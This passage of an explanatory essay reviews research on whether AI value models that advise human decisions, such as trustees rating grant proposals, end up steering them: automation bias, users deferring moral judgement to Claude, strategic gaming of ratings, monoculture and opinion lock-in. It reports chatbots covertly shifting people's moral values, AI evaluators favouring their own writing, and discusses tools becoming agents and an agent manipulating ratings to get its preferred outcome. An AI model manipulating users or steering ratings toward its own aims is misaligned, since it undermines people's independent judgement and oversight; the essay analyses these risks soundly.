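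| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to follow wrong advice, out of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to follow wrong advice, when the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to follow correct advice, out of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The first two rows show how much the choice of denominator matters. The 7% in the pathology study is also a share of all estimates, so the rate among cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong must be higher.

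Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they follow wrong advice. The true gap is probably much smaller, because the count seems to include participants whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the count covered every easier round with AI advice. If it left those participants out, the figures would imply that both groups rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations that contradicted their first answer, which seems unlikely.

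The cadets may have followed less wrong advice partly because they were better at the task. In practice rounds they were right 77% of the time, while the public was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. People who can't do a task themselves have good reason to take advice. The difference in how often the two groups followed wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but the public had also taken the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

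The cadets were also more selective than the public. Across AI and human advisors, they switched in 8.5% of cases when told that the advisor was extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. The public switched about equally often after either description. Trustees would find it hard to do what the cadets did, because they have no such record of the value model's reliability.

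Experiments on automation bias often differ on whether it occurs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed a set of experiments in which nine found the bias and four did not. Most of the nine tested either paid online workers with no stake in the result or experts doing something outside their normal work. The few that gave experts a realistic task from their own field found much weaker bias, and the four that found none also used experts on such tasks. The experiments differed in other ways, including task difficulty, so the pattern doesn't prove that expertise or motivation makes people careful. But it is a reason to expect less automation bias from trustees who know their field than from people paid by the task.

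A more accurate model won't necessarily solve the problem, because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that concluded people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. The foundation's trustees are therefore least likely to catch rare flaws. If only one winning proposal in a hundred is slick, they will have approved dozens of sound ones before they see it.

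### Judges with risk scores

Judges are experts who make serious decisions, and many now see a computed score before they decide. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when judges sentencing people for felonies began to receive predictions of who would reoffend.

The scores influenced the judges. In an earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac found that people with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones. But judges systematically departed from the recommendations tied to the scores, and seemed to use the scores less over time. In the final version, they detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

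This is evidence that people don't inevitably defer more as they get used to a rating. It also shows that overriding a rating isn't valuable in itself. Stevenson and Doleac think the judges' discretion is at least part of why reoffending didn't fall. They add that the pattern of departures suggests the judges had other aims. If a judge was also considering how much punishment a crime deserved, for instance, we can't tell from reoffending rates whether the departures were mistakes. It would be similarly hard to tell whether trustees were mistaken to override a value model.

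Whether people defer to ratings also depends on the institution they work in. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) had already argued, in a brief about reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, that the effects of risk scores depend crucially on how judges use them. People have reasons to defer that are unrelated to accuracy. Trustees whose chosen project fails can point to the rating if they followed it, but have to defend the choice alone if they overrode it. If the board punishes failures only when trustees overrode the rating, trustees will soon always follow the model.

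### When the advice is about right and wrong

A pathologist who doubts an AI's advice can count the cells, and a cadet can look at the wings again. Trustees who doubt a value model's verdict can check some of the facts behind it, but they ultimately have to compare it with their own moral judgement. That comparison is only useful if the advice hasn't already changed their judgement.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, showed that ChatGPT gave conflicting moral advice and that this advice still influenced people's judgements, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. The participants also underestimated how much it had influenced them. That version of ChatGPT is long obsolete, but people may be just as susceptible to advice now.

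In a follow-up study, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the same researchers had participants consider whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice influenced their judgements even when it came without an argument, so they can't have been responding only to the quality of the reasoning. A bare number between 0 and 1 might have a similar effect on trustees.

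*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies, with 1,925 participants in total, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did. Some decisions weren't affected, particularly those based on negative emotions. People with a strong fear of being wrong were more easily influenced by both kinds of advice, regardless of how much they trusted AI. People sceptical of AI were better at catching errors in Beck's factual task, but choosing sceptical trustees may not give a foundation the same protection on moral questions.

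A model's advice can also change from one version to the next. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian, meaning more favorable to harming one person for the sake of several. If trustees follow their ratings closely, a software update could change the foundation's priorities without a vote.

The largest effects on moral views come from a small experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026). Its 53 participants rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to change their minds and four with one that wasn't. The persuasive chatbot moved their ratings by 0.74 to 1.58 standard deviations, towards stricter judgements in some cases and more lenient ones in others. Two weeks later the shifts were larger, at 1.04 to 2.07 standard deviations.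 Their views on punishment did not change. The participants had not realized that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and found it no more convincing than the other one.

With so few participants, the exact effect sizes are uncertain. The chatbot was also trying to persuade, which a value model would not normally do, and conversations with the ordinary chatbot had no effect. Still, the experiment shows that people can adopt a moral view from a chatbot and keep it without knowing where it came from. If ratings had even a fraction of this effect, the trustees would gradually come to agree with the model and override it less often, even if they were as careful as before. Their agreement would then be poor evidence that the model was right.

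There is also some evidence that people want to keep their independence. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them advice from three AI advisors on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. One advisor recommended the option that the participant's values favoured but gave reasons the participant didn't share. Another appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. The third appealed to the participant's values and recommended the option they favoured.

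When participants chose whom to ask, they picked the second advisor 40% of the time, more often than either of the others, which means many wanted something other than confirmation. When they imagined new tasks, they wanted none of the advisors in 12% of choices about whom to consult, but in 38% of choices about whom to let act on their behalf. These choices were hypothetical and don't show how well people would have judged the advice. An advisor that appeals to someone's own values while recommending the opposite of what those values favour may be offering a useful challenge, or it may be making a persuasive mistake.

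### What people ask Claude to decide for them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real behaviour, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. It looked for three kinds of harm: people coming to hold false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really their own, and taking actions that conflict with their values.

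A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for harm. For value judgements, this means a user hands moral questions over to the AI. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. When the researchers compared the second model's ratings with human ratings, more than 95% were within one level. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, so the rates are approximate.

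According to Anthropic's summary of the research, about 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgements. In a severe case, the user systematically outsources moral judgement, for example by telling Claude that they trust only its ethical guidance. Mild cases, in which someone occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on a question of values, occurred in roughly 1 in 70 conversations.

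The overall rate is low partly because most people use Claude for other things. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In the relationship and lifestyle conversations, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative. Claude often gave a firm verdict, and they rarely disputed it. Anthropic stresses that these users asked for the verdicts themselves, without anyone pushing them.

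Sharma and colleagues do not regard deference as harmful in itself. Whether deferring to a doctor is bad for a patient, for example, depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interest. But a conversation counts as moderate on their scale if the user regularly relies on the AI for value judgements and it becomes the arbiter of right and wrong. Trustees who used a value model in an ordinary way, asking for a verdict on every proposal and seldom disagreeing, would fit that description.

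Evidence of actual harm was much rarer. The researchers found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of the December conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it. The researchers found no cases of actual harm to value judgements in this sample, but their method could detect such harm only if the user showed it in the same conversation, for example by expressing regret. Someone who adopts Claude's view of a friend and never questions it would not be counted, so the true rate is unknown.

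To study change over time, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The cause is unclear. The share also rose within high-risk topics, so a change in what people discussed can't fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, and as Claude makes fewer simple mistakes, complaints about those mistakes may make up less of the sample. The trend therefore doesn't show that people in general are deferring more.

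Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm. But where there were signs of actual harm, users gave fewer thumbs-ups than average to conversations in which they seemed to have made value judgements or taken actions that weren't truly their own. They still gave more to those in which they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Approval at the time is therefore a poor test of whether someone is still deciding for themselves. If a foundation asked its trustees how satisfied they were with the value model, the most satisfied might be those who had stopped thinking about its verdicts.

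Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model (a reward model trained to predict which answer people would prefer) would give higher scores to answers that take over a user's judgement. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each. They then used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best of up to 32 responses. Picking from more responses did not substantially change the share that took over the user's judgement. The prompts were artificial and the model that classified the responses was inconsistent, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. On these prompts, selecting harder for answers the preference model scored highly would have done little to change how often Claude decided moral questions for people.

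## Does the influence add up across many users and deployments?

Suppose a thousand foundations consult the same value model. Each compares a handful of proposals, nobody trains an AI on the ratings, and trustees override the model when they see good reason to. No single foundation optimizes much. Their combined influence could still be large, because charities adapt to whatever many funders reward, all the foundations share the model's mistakes, and foundations also choose which model to consult.

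### Applicants who know the rule

Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so a school could use the number of books to help choose its pupils. Once parents knew this, they could fill the attic with books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce the problem of rating people who change what they present to get a better rating.

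"Strategic Classification" describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change some features, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will change its features to turn a rejection into an acceptance if the cost is less than 2. Jury wants to judge Contestant by its original features.

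Sometimes Jury can raise its threshold to counter gaming. Suppose strong charities have at least six letters of community support and weak ones have at most three, so a threshold of five separates them perfectly. If the threshold becomes known, and a grant is worth the effort of collecting up to four more letters, weak charities can reach seven and pass. With a threshold of eight, the weak charities fail again and the strong ones can still pass, although some have to spend time collecting more letters. Hardt and colleagues prove that a similar approach comes close to the best achievable accuracy whenever the effort assigned to each set of features doesn't depend on where the applicant started. They also tested it on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using a rough model of the effort spammers would need, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

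The remedy fails if applicants can change the feature without effort or expense. When a language model can give any proposal the style that the value model scores highly, weak and strong applicants can both meet any threshold, and the style no longer distinguishes them.

Keeping the rule secret helps only for a while, because outsiders can often infer it from who gets accepted. A consultant would have far more decisions to learn from if a thousand foundations published their grants than if only one did, and wouldn't need to query the model.

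Some adaptation is welcome. A charity that hires a better accountant because the ratings reward clear budgets has really improved. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove that anyone designing a rule to encourage improvement has to solve a causal inference problem: distinguishing the features that produce quality from those that only accompany it. A value model can be good at spotting strong proposals without having solved that problem.

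Updating the model more often doesn't necessarily put its developer in control. According to *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), the side that adapts more slowly effectively moves first, and the faster side responds to it. A developer who updates the model faster than charities adapt ends up reacting to them.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default will charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions like this performative, and its theory includes strategic classification as a special case. The paper distinguishes two properties that coincide in ordinary machine learning. A model is *stable* if it is the best fit to the data that appear after people start using it, so retraining would leave it unchanged. It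 is *optimal* if no other model would have had a lower error, counting each model's effect on the data.

Suppose, for example, that the foundations' model predicts whether a project will succeed. Without ratings, 70% of projects from established charities and 30% from new ones would succeed. A good rating also attracts other donors, so each 10 points a rating is above 50% raises the chance of success by 2 points, and each 10 points below lowers it by 2. These figures fit an example by Perdomo and colleagues, in which the model has one adjustable number, the gap between its predictions and 50%. The stable gap is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal gap is μ/(1 − 2ε), where μ is the gap without ratings and ε is the strength of the feedback. Here μ and ε are both 0.2.

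| Model | Predicted success (established / new) | Actual success (established / new) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data from before the ratings | 70% / 30% | 74% / 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% / 25% | 75% / 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% / 17% | 77% / 23% | 0.183 |

If the developer keeps retraining the first model on new results, it soon becomes the stable one. A foundation that then compared the predictions with the results would find that they matched exactly, even though the ratings had lowered new charities' success rate from 30% to 25%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable model produces cannot show that the model isn't the best fit.

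The optimal model exaggerates, but its overall error is still lower because it pushes outcomes towards the extremes, where they are easier to predict. It is also the worst of the three for new charities. In this theory, a model is "optimal" if it has the lowest error, whether or not anyone benefits.

To find the optimal model, the developer has to know what would have happened under other models, which the existing data don't show. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as good prediction in hindsight and optimality as a counterfactual claim. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close to each other when the data respond only mildly to the model and the error measure is well behaved. They can be far apart otherwise, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest error.

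In the charity example, the rating becomes more closely connected to what it measures because it helps bring about what it predicts. For this reason, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating performative prediction as just another name for Goodhart's law.

The theory concerns outcomes that someone can eventually observe, such as defaults. A rating shouldn't change what people would approve of after full reflection, so the theory doesn't apply directly to a perfect estimate of this idealized approval. It does apply to a value model that its developer updates using people's actual approval, since earlier ratings may have influenced that approval.

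### What a ranking did to law schools

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools, mainly to help applicants choose between them. Applicants, employers and university presidents all used the ranking, so the schools couldn't ignore it, even though nobody had set it up as a target for them.

Espeland and Sauder (2007), in *Rankings and Reactivity*, studied how the schools responded. Schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Some admitted students with lower scores to part-time programmes, whose students' scores the ranking didn't count at the time. Some hired their own graduates for short periods to raise their employment figures. Nearly every school analysed the components of its rank to see which it could most easily change, and many set numerical targets for test scores and grades.

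Espeland and Sauder identify two processes behind these changes. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, since part of a school's rank came from a reputation survey, and people who know little about a school may judge it by last year's rank. The other is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of one thing. In the ranking, a school that specialized in training local public defenders was simply below another school.

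Law school rankings are probably the best historical case of a measure that began as advice and reshaped what it measured. The ranking method was published, so schools could calculate how a change in test scores would affect their rank. Charities would have no such formula for a value model, but they could have a new draft rated in seconds, while a law school had to wait a year for its next rank.

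### Writing for an AI reader

People adapt to AI assessment even when they don't know what the AI rewards. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people who believed an AI would assess them stressed their analytical side and played down intuition and emotion. The researchers' article for the American Association for Physician Leadership, *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*, describes 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants, some in the laboratory and some with a company that sells game-based hiring tests. If charities likewise shared a belief about AI, their proposals could all move in the same direction before the value model had rated any of them, and the move might not raise their ratings.

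Other people try to find out what AI systems actually prefer. Companies already pay to have their web pages rewritten so that AI search engines will use them, which is known as generative engine optimization. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), Wu, Zhong and colleagues automated this. They had leading language models explain their preferences, turned the explanations into rules, and rewrote pages to follow them. The pages became more prominent in the engines' answers, which remained as useful as before. In *E-GEO* (2025), which tested product listings, the successful rewrites converged on one strategy that worked across different searches, products and AI engines. A short instruction to the engine to flag questionable content removed the benefit of blatant manipulation and pushed the rewrites towards more honest prose.

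Written rules like these spread easily, because one company can discover them and sell them to thousands of others. They also carry over to cases nobody has tested. A charity could follow a guide to getting high ratings from the value model without ever having seen a rating.

Applicants who write with the same model that rates them may adapt to it without any guide. In a simulated recruitment study, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 chose shortlists of four candidates. Each tended to favour résumés it had written over human-written ones, across occupations. In the *LLM-REVal* simulation of peer review, AI reviewers initially accepted 78% of papers written by a language model and 49% of those by people.

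The most recent evidence is *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), an audit in which 11 models wrote applications for 50 candidates for each of 10 jobs, and 9 models assessed them. The evaluators largely favored the same writing models, whatever the candidate's qualifications, and also favored their own writing. Applications written by models that applicants could run on their own computers consistently did worse. Both preferences came partly from features of style, which the evaluators often rewarded or penalized unanimously. The choice of model can therefore affect which of two equally qualified applicants is favored.

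The gains from deliberate revision may be smaller than they look. In the experiment by Hatzel and colleagues, scores rose for 36% of papers after cosmetic editing, but also for 27% without any editing, because the reviewer's scores varied. Scores fell for 22% of the edited papers and 28% of the unedited ones. The average gain was small, and allowing the model to invent results didn't increase it. The same model did the reviewing and the editing, so the experiment can't show whether a different model or a person would have scored the edited papers higher.

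These studies are closer to the foundation's situation than law-school rankings are, because they use language models to evaluate text. But the models rate suitability for a job, scientific merit or usefulness in a search, and none of the studies measures approval after reflection.

### One advisor, one set of mistakes

A shared model can do harm even if no applicant adapts to it. Suppose a good proposal goes to five foundations, each with its own assessor who wrongly refuses one good proposal in five. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse it is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. Now suppose all five use the same value model instead, and it wrongly refuses only one good proposal in ten. If the model gives each foundation the same answer, the chance that all five refuse the proposal rises to 1 in 10.

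| For every 1,000 good proposals | Wrong refusals | Proposals that nobody funds |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate assessors | 1,000 | fewer than 1 |
| One shared value model | 500 | 100 |

The model makes half as many mistakes, but they all affect the same hundred charities. If it misreads a youth theatre's application because the theatre wrote it as a dialogue, all five foundations reject it, and applying to a sixth that uses the model won't help.

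This is called algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that it can also lower the average quality of decisions. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each hires the remaining candidate it ranks highest. Each firm can use its own staff's ranking or an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for both firms.

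A small example with two foundations shows the problem. Three proposals are worth 10, 5 and 0. Each foundation's trustees rank the best proposal first 57% of the time, and the model does so 60% of the time. Each pair of proposals in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the trustees and by 0.46 for the model. The table gives the average value of a foundation's grant.

| This foundation uses | Other foundation uses its trustees | Other foundation uses the model |
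|---|---|---|
| Its own trustees | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The model | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each foundation does better by adopting the model, whatever the other does. But when both adopt it, they average 6.18, less than the 6.21 they would have averaged if both had relied on their trustees. This is because the second foundation to choose gets no new information from a shared list. If the model has wrongly ranked a weak proposal second, that foundation funds it, whereas separate trustees would have assessed the remaining proposals afresh.

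Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no matter how accurate the firms' own staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that creates this trap. The proof requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate must still be better on average than its second candidate. Second, a firm that chooses after another must do better when the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking.

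The loss in the example is only half a percent, and it disappears if the model ranks the best proposal first about 60.5% of the time instead of 59.8%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is similarly reassuring about a related hiring market, where it puts a limit on the total loss and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models of monoculture. Its measure of total welfare also depends only on the quality of the people hired, so welfare can stay high even when every employer turns away the same good candidates.

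Shared errors also don't cancel out. If a thousand foundations each overvalued or undervalued polished writing independently, their average error would be about 32 times smaller than a typical foundation's. If they all use the same model and it overvalues polish, their average error is as large as the model's. This happens even if the foundations learn nothing from one another, because the same weights produce all the ratings.

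Buying models from different companies would help less than it seems to if those models have similar preferences, as the evaluators in the hiring audit did. Banning models may not preserve independent judgement either. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested two policies at ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference. One banned any use of language models in reviewing. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge the work. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used one anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use.

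Papers under the two policies had nearly the same average scores (3.31 and 3.32) and acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%). This is some evidence that limited assistance doesn't distort decisions much. It is weaker evidence about letting models judge papers, because neither policy allowed that and many reviewers in both groups broke the rules. The averages could also be similar even if the policy affected which papers were accepted.

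### Advisors compete for users

Foundations choose their advisors, and developers decide which versions to keep. Suppose 1% of foundations use one variant of the value model, and in every round its number of users grows 5% more than its rivals' does. Perhaps its ratings agree slightly more often with what trustees already think. Its share *s* of the market after *t* rounds then satisfies

s/(1 − s) = (1/99) × 1.05ᵗ.

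The variant has about 10% of the market after 50 rounds, 57% after 100, and 94% after 150. This shift amounts to only about 0.2 bits of optimization pressure after 50 rounds and 2.8 bits after 100, measured over models instead of proposals. No foundation has searched for an agreeable model, and a typical trustee might not notice how this variant differs from the others.

Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. If users could tell which variant was more accurate, its accuracy might give it the advantage, and competition would improve the advice. That works reasonably well for weather forecasts, which people can check the next day. With idealized approval, users can check only whether a verdict seems right to them, and their satisfaction is a poor guide to whether they are still judging for themselves.

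The influence carries over from one round to the next through the developer's decisions about which weights to keep serving and which version to build on. The 5% advantage is an assumption, and a real advantage might not last, because a new release could replace every variant long before the fiftieth round. Some of the advantage would survive if the developer trained the new release on the old one's popular answers. Developers selected models partly on users' reactions for Meta's 15 successive chatbot versions and the GPT-4o update. But those systems were companions and general assistants, and nobody seems to have measured how popularity and accuracy are related among models that give advice about values.

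Buyers could also push in the other direction. The hiring audit found large differences between evaluator models in how much an applicant's choice of writing software affected the result, so an employer who read it could pick a fairer model. For buyers to do the same with value models, someone would have to run a comparable audit, and enough foundations would have to care about the results.

### Beliefs that come back as advice

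A popular AI advisor can influence the people who later provide its training data. Suppose trustees tell the model that local projects deserve priority. The developer trains the next version on such conversations, and it now rates local projects higher. The trustees take this as independent confirmation, although it came from their own opinion, and they repeat that opinion with more confidence. The following version is then trained on these more confident statements.

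Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, turn this into a mathematical model with one AI and N − 1 people. Everyone is trying to estimate the same unknown number, and each person keeps getting new evidence of their own. The AI combines what people tell it, giving each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and they give its answer a weight of λ₂. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

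(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

Above this threshold, confidence in the feedback loop grows exponentially, while each person's own evidence grows only linearly. New evidence therefore counts for less and less, and early errors become permanent. Below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. With a thousand foundations, about 0.03 would be enough, so the danger seems to increase with the number of users, but only if the AI treats each additional user as additional evidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), the number of users would cancel out, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger.

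The researchers also ran a simulation with 100 agents played by a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Each agent held an opinion on a contested topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, the agents consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which they believed to be an expert but which only summarized their own views. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged close to one end of the scale. The simulation shows how the loop can work, but the researchers told the agents to consult the authority and how far to trust it. They also gave the agents no new outside evidence. Real people can also talk to each other or ignore the authority.

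Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through one website over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured the variety of those about morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, this variety should begin to fall faster when a version trained on newer human data replaces the old one. On their main measure, it did at all three replacements they could study, though other measures gave mixed results for one of them.

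The longer trends were less consistent. Over the year, the variety of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed individual heavy users and adjusted for other influences, all six estimates pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed around the same times, and they could not trace any user's message into a later model's training data. A narrower range of moral topics is also very different from agreement on a false belief, since people can discuss the same few questions and still disagree about the answers. They suggest randomized experiments as the next step and say the companies running the chatbots are best placed to run them.

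## Does every consequential use end as optimization?

A foundation might avoid all four routes. Its applicants never see a rating, nobody trains an AI on the ratings, the trustees override the model when they should, and few other foundations use it. The ratings still influence which proposals get money, year after year. A general argument holds that this is enough for advice to collapse into optimization eventually:

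1. Advice that matters changes some choices.
2. The changed choices favour highly rated options.
3. Favouring highly rated options is selection on the rating.
4. Selection accumulates as people keep using the advice.
5. Enough selection exploits the proxy error.

If all five premises are true, every consequential use of a value model ends in collapse in the strong sense, where options are chosen because the model overrates them. Much of the argument comes from an older debate about whether an AI that only gives advice is safer than one that acts.

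### Tools and agents

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. The institute wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent AI safe goals. Karnofsky objected that it had neglected a safer option, which he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The software has no goal of its own that tricking someone would serve.

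Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then summarizes the result for a person, while an agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could nearly always choose either second step, and that a very capable tool would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

Yudkowsky replied the same year, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, that summarizing is harder than it sounds. A chess computer can recommend a move, but its full reason is a search through billions of positions. If an AI says that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may have to accept the claim on trust. The program therefore has to choose what to tell the user, and any rule for choosing can go wrong. A program that picks whichever explanation leads to the best outcome may pick a false one.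 A program that selects only for accuracy may favor predictions that come true because the user believes them.

This objection is stronger against a language model that writes a page of reasons with its rating than against a value model that returns only a number, because a number leaves little room for choosing an explanation. Yudkowsky also wrote that he had tried to say exactly what a human's approval of an AI's suggestion adds, and had made little progress.

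Stuart Armstrong went further in *Tools want to become agents*, arguing that a tool searching for the best plan will consider every resource its owners have, including the tool itself. For many goals, the best plan is then to turn the tool into an agent. This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might just lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which Armstrong considered an indirect way of making it an agent. When a commenter objected that a tool told to produce one plan and stop would do so, Armstrong answered that stopping doesn't limit what the plan contains.

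The foundation's model doesn't write plans, so it can't propose its own promotion and could only rate such a proposal highly if someone else made it. But a drafting tool and a value model together do what Armstrong's planner does, since the tool generates options and the model picks among them.

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that people check a tool's answers less as they use and trust it more. In its Google Maps example, directions are only useful if drivers follow them. Once enough drivers do, the software in effect controls their driving, and it can make traffic worse for everyone by finding the best route for each driver separately.

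Always following a model's advice gives its ratings more influence, but it doesn't make the model an agent with an aim. One test is whether the ratings would change if the trustees secretly reversed their rule and funded the lowest-rated proposal. An agent that wanted a particular charity to win would lower that charity's rating as soon as it found out, while a model that only estimates idealized approval would give the same ratings as before.

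This is a better answer to Armstrong's remark than to the five-step argument, which doesn't assume the model has aims. Karnofsky may be right that a tool has no reason to deceive, but a foundation that searches hard enough for high ratings will still find options that the tool rates highly by mistake.

### What the first three premises establish

If "matters" means "changes a choice", the first premise is true by definition. But advice can be useful without changing a choice. A low rating might prompt the trustees to call an applicant and learn that their original plan was sound. They then make the same grant with better reason, and the ratings have put no optimization pressure on the choice.

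The second premise is usually true, but it covers very different practices. In the example where 2% of proposals are slick, a foundation that funds the top-rated of four averages 0.84 in true approval. A second foundation could reject the bottom half of the ratings and choose at random from the rest. Half of all proposals survive, so the pressure is 1 bit, about the same as the 0.9 bits for best-of-4. The second foundation averages 0.88, and 4% of its grants go to slick proposals, compared with 8% for the first. It does better because this model's errors are at the top of the ranking. If a model gave very low ratings to unusual but excellent projects, rejecting the bottom half would be the worse method.

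The third premise follows from the definition of optimization pressure. Together, the three premises show that useful advice exerts some pressure, which is collapse in the weak sense. The premises set no minimum amount of pressure and give no reason to expect it to grow. In this weak sense, the trustees are already optimizing, and so is a person reading restaurant reviews.

### Do separate choices add up?

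The argument depends on the fourth premise to get from a little selection to a lot. Suppose one proposal in a million is slick. Four million ratings could help a million foundations each choose among four proposals, or they could help one foundation compare all four million and fund the highest-rated one.

| | A million choices among four | One choice among four million |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on each grant, at most | 0.64 nats | 14.2 nats |
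| Pressure added up over all grants, at most | 636,000 nats | 14.2 nats |
| Slick grants | about 4 in a million | 98% chance that the only grant is slick |

The total pressure is far higher in the first case, but it is spread over a million decisions. Each decision is still a best-of-4 choice, so the average quality of the grants is the same whether there are ten or a million. More choices produce more bad grants, but the fifth premise holds only if the *rate* of bad grants rises.

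A search that builds on its earlier results can optimize a document much further, as it did for the applicant with fourteen stylistic features. Suppose every paragraph of a proposal could take four forms, and the form rated highest is slightly misleading. A writer who picks the top-rated form of one paragraph in each of ten unrelated proposals uses forty ratings and ends up with ten proposals that each contain one misleading paragraph. If the ten paragraphs make up a single proposal, the same forty ratings produce a proposal that misleads from beginning to end. Someone who chose the forms at random would write that proposal about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). The writer applies 20 bits of pressure in both cases, but in the second it all falls on one document.

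Selection therefore accumulates when later options build on earlier results, which is what persistence means. Even then, it has to act faster than its effects are lost. Suppose that 1% of applicants write in a slick style, and that the ratings raise the odds of an applicant using it by 5% per round, because slick applicants win more often and others copy them. If nobody new ever applied, the style would eventually take over. But suppose newcomers replace some applicants each round, and only 1% of newcomers use the style. If they replace 2% of applicants per round, the style levels off at about 59%. If they replace 10%, it levels off at 1.8%. The ratings favour the style equally in both cases, but in the second, newcomers dilute it faster than the ratings can spread it.

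The trustees' deference can also grow, but only until they always follow the top rating. After that, more trust has no further effect unless they also consider more proposals.

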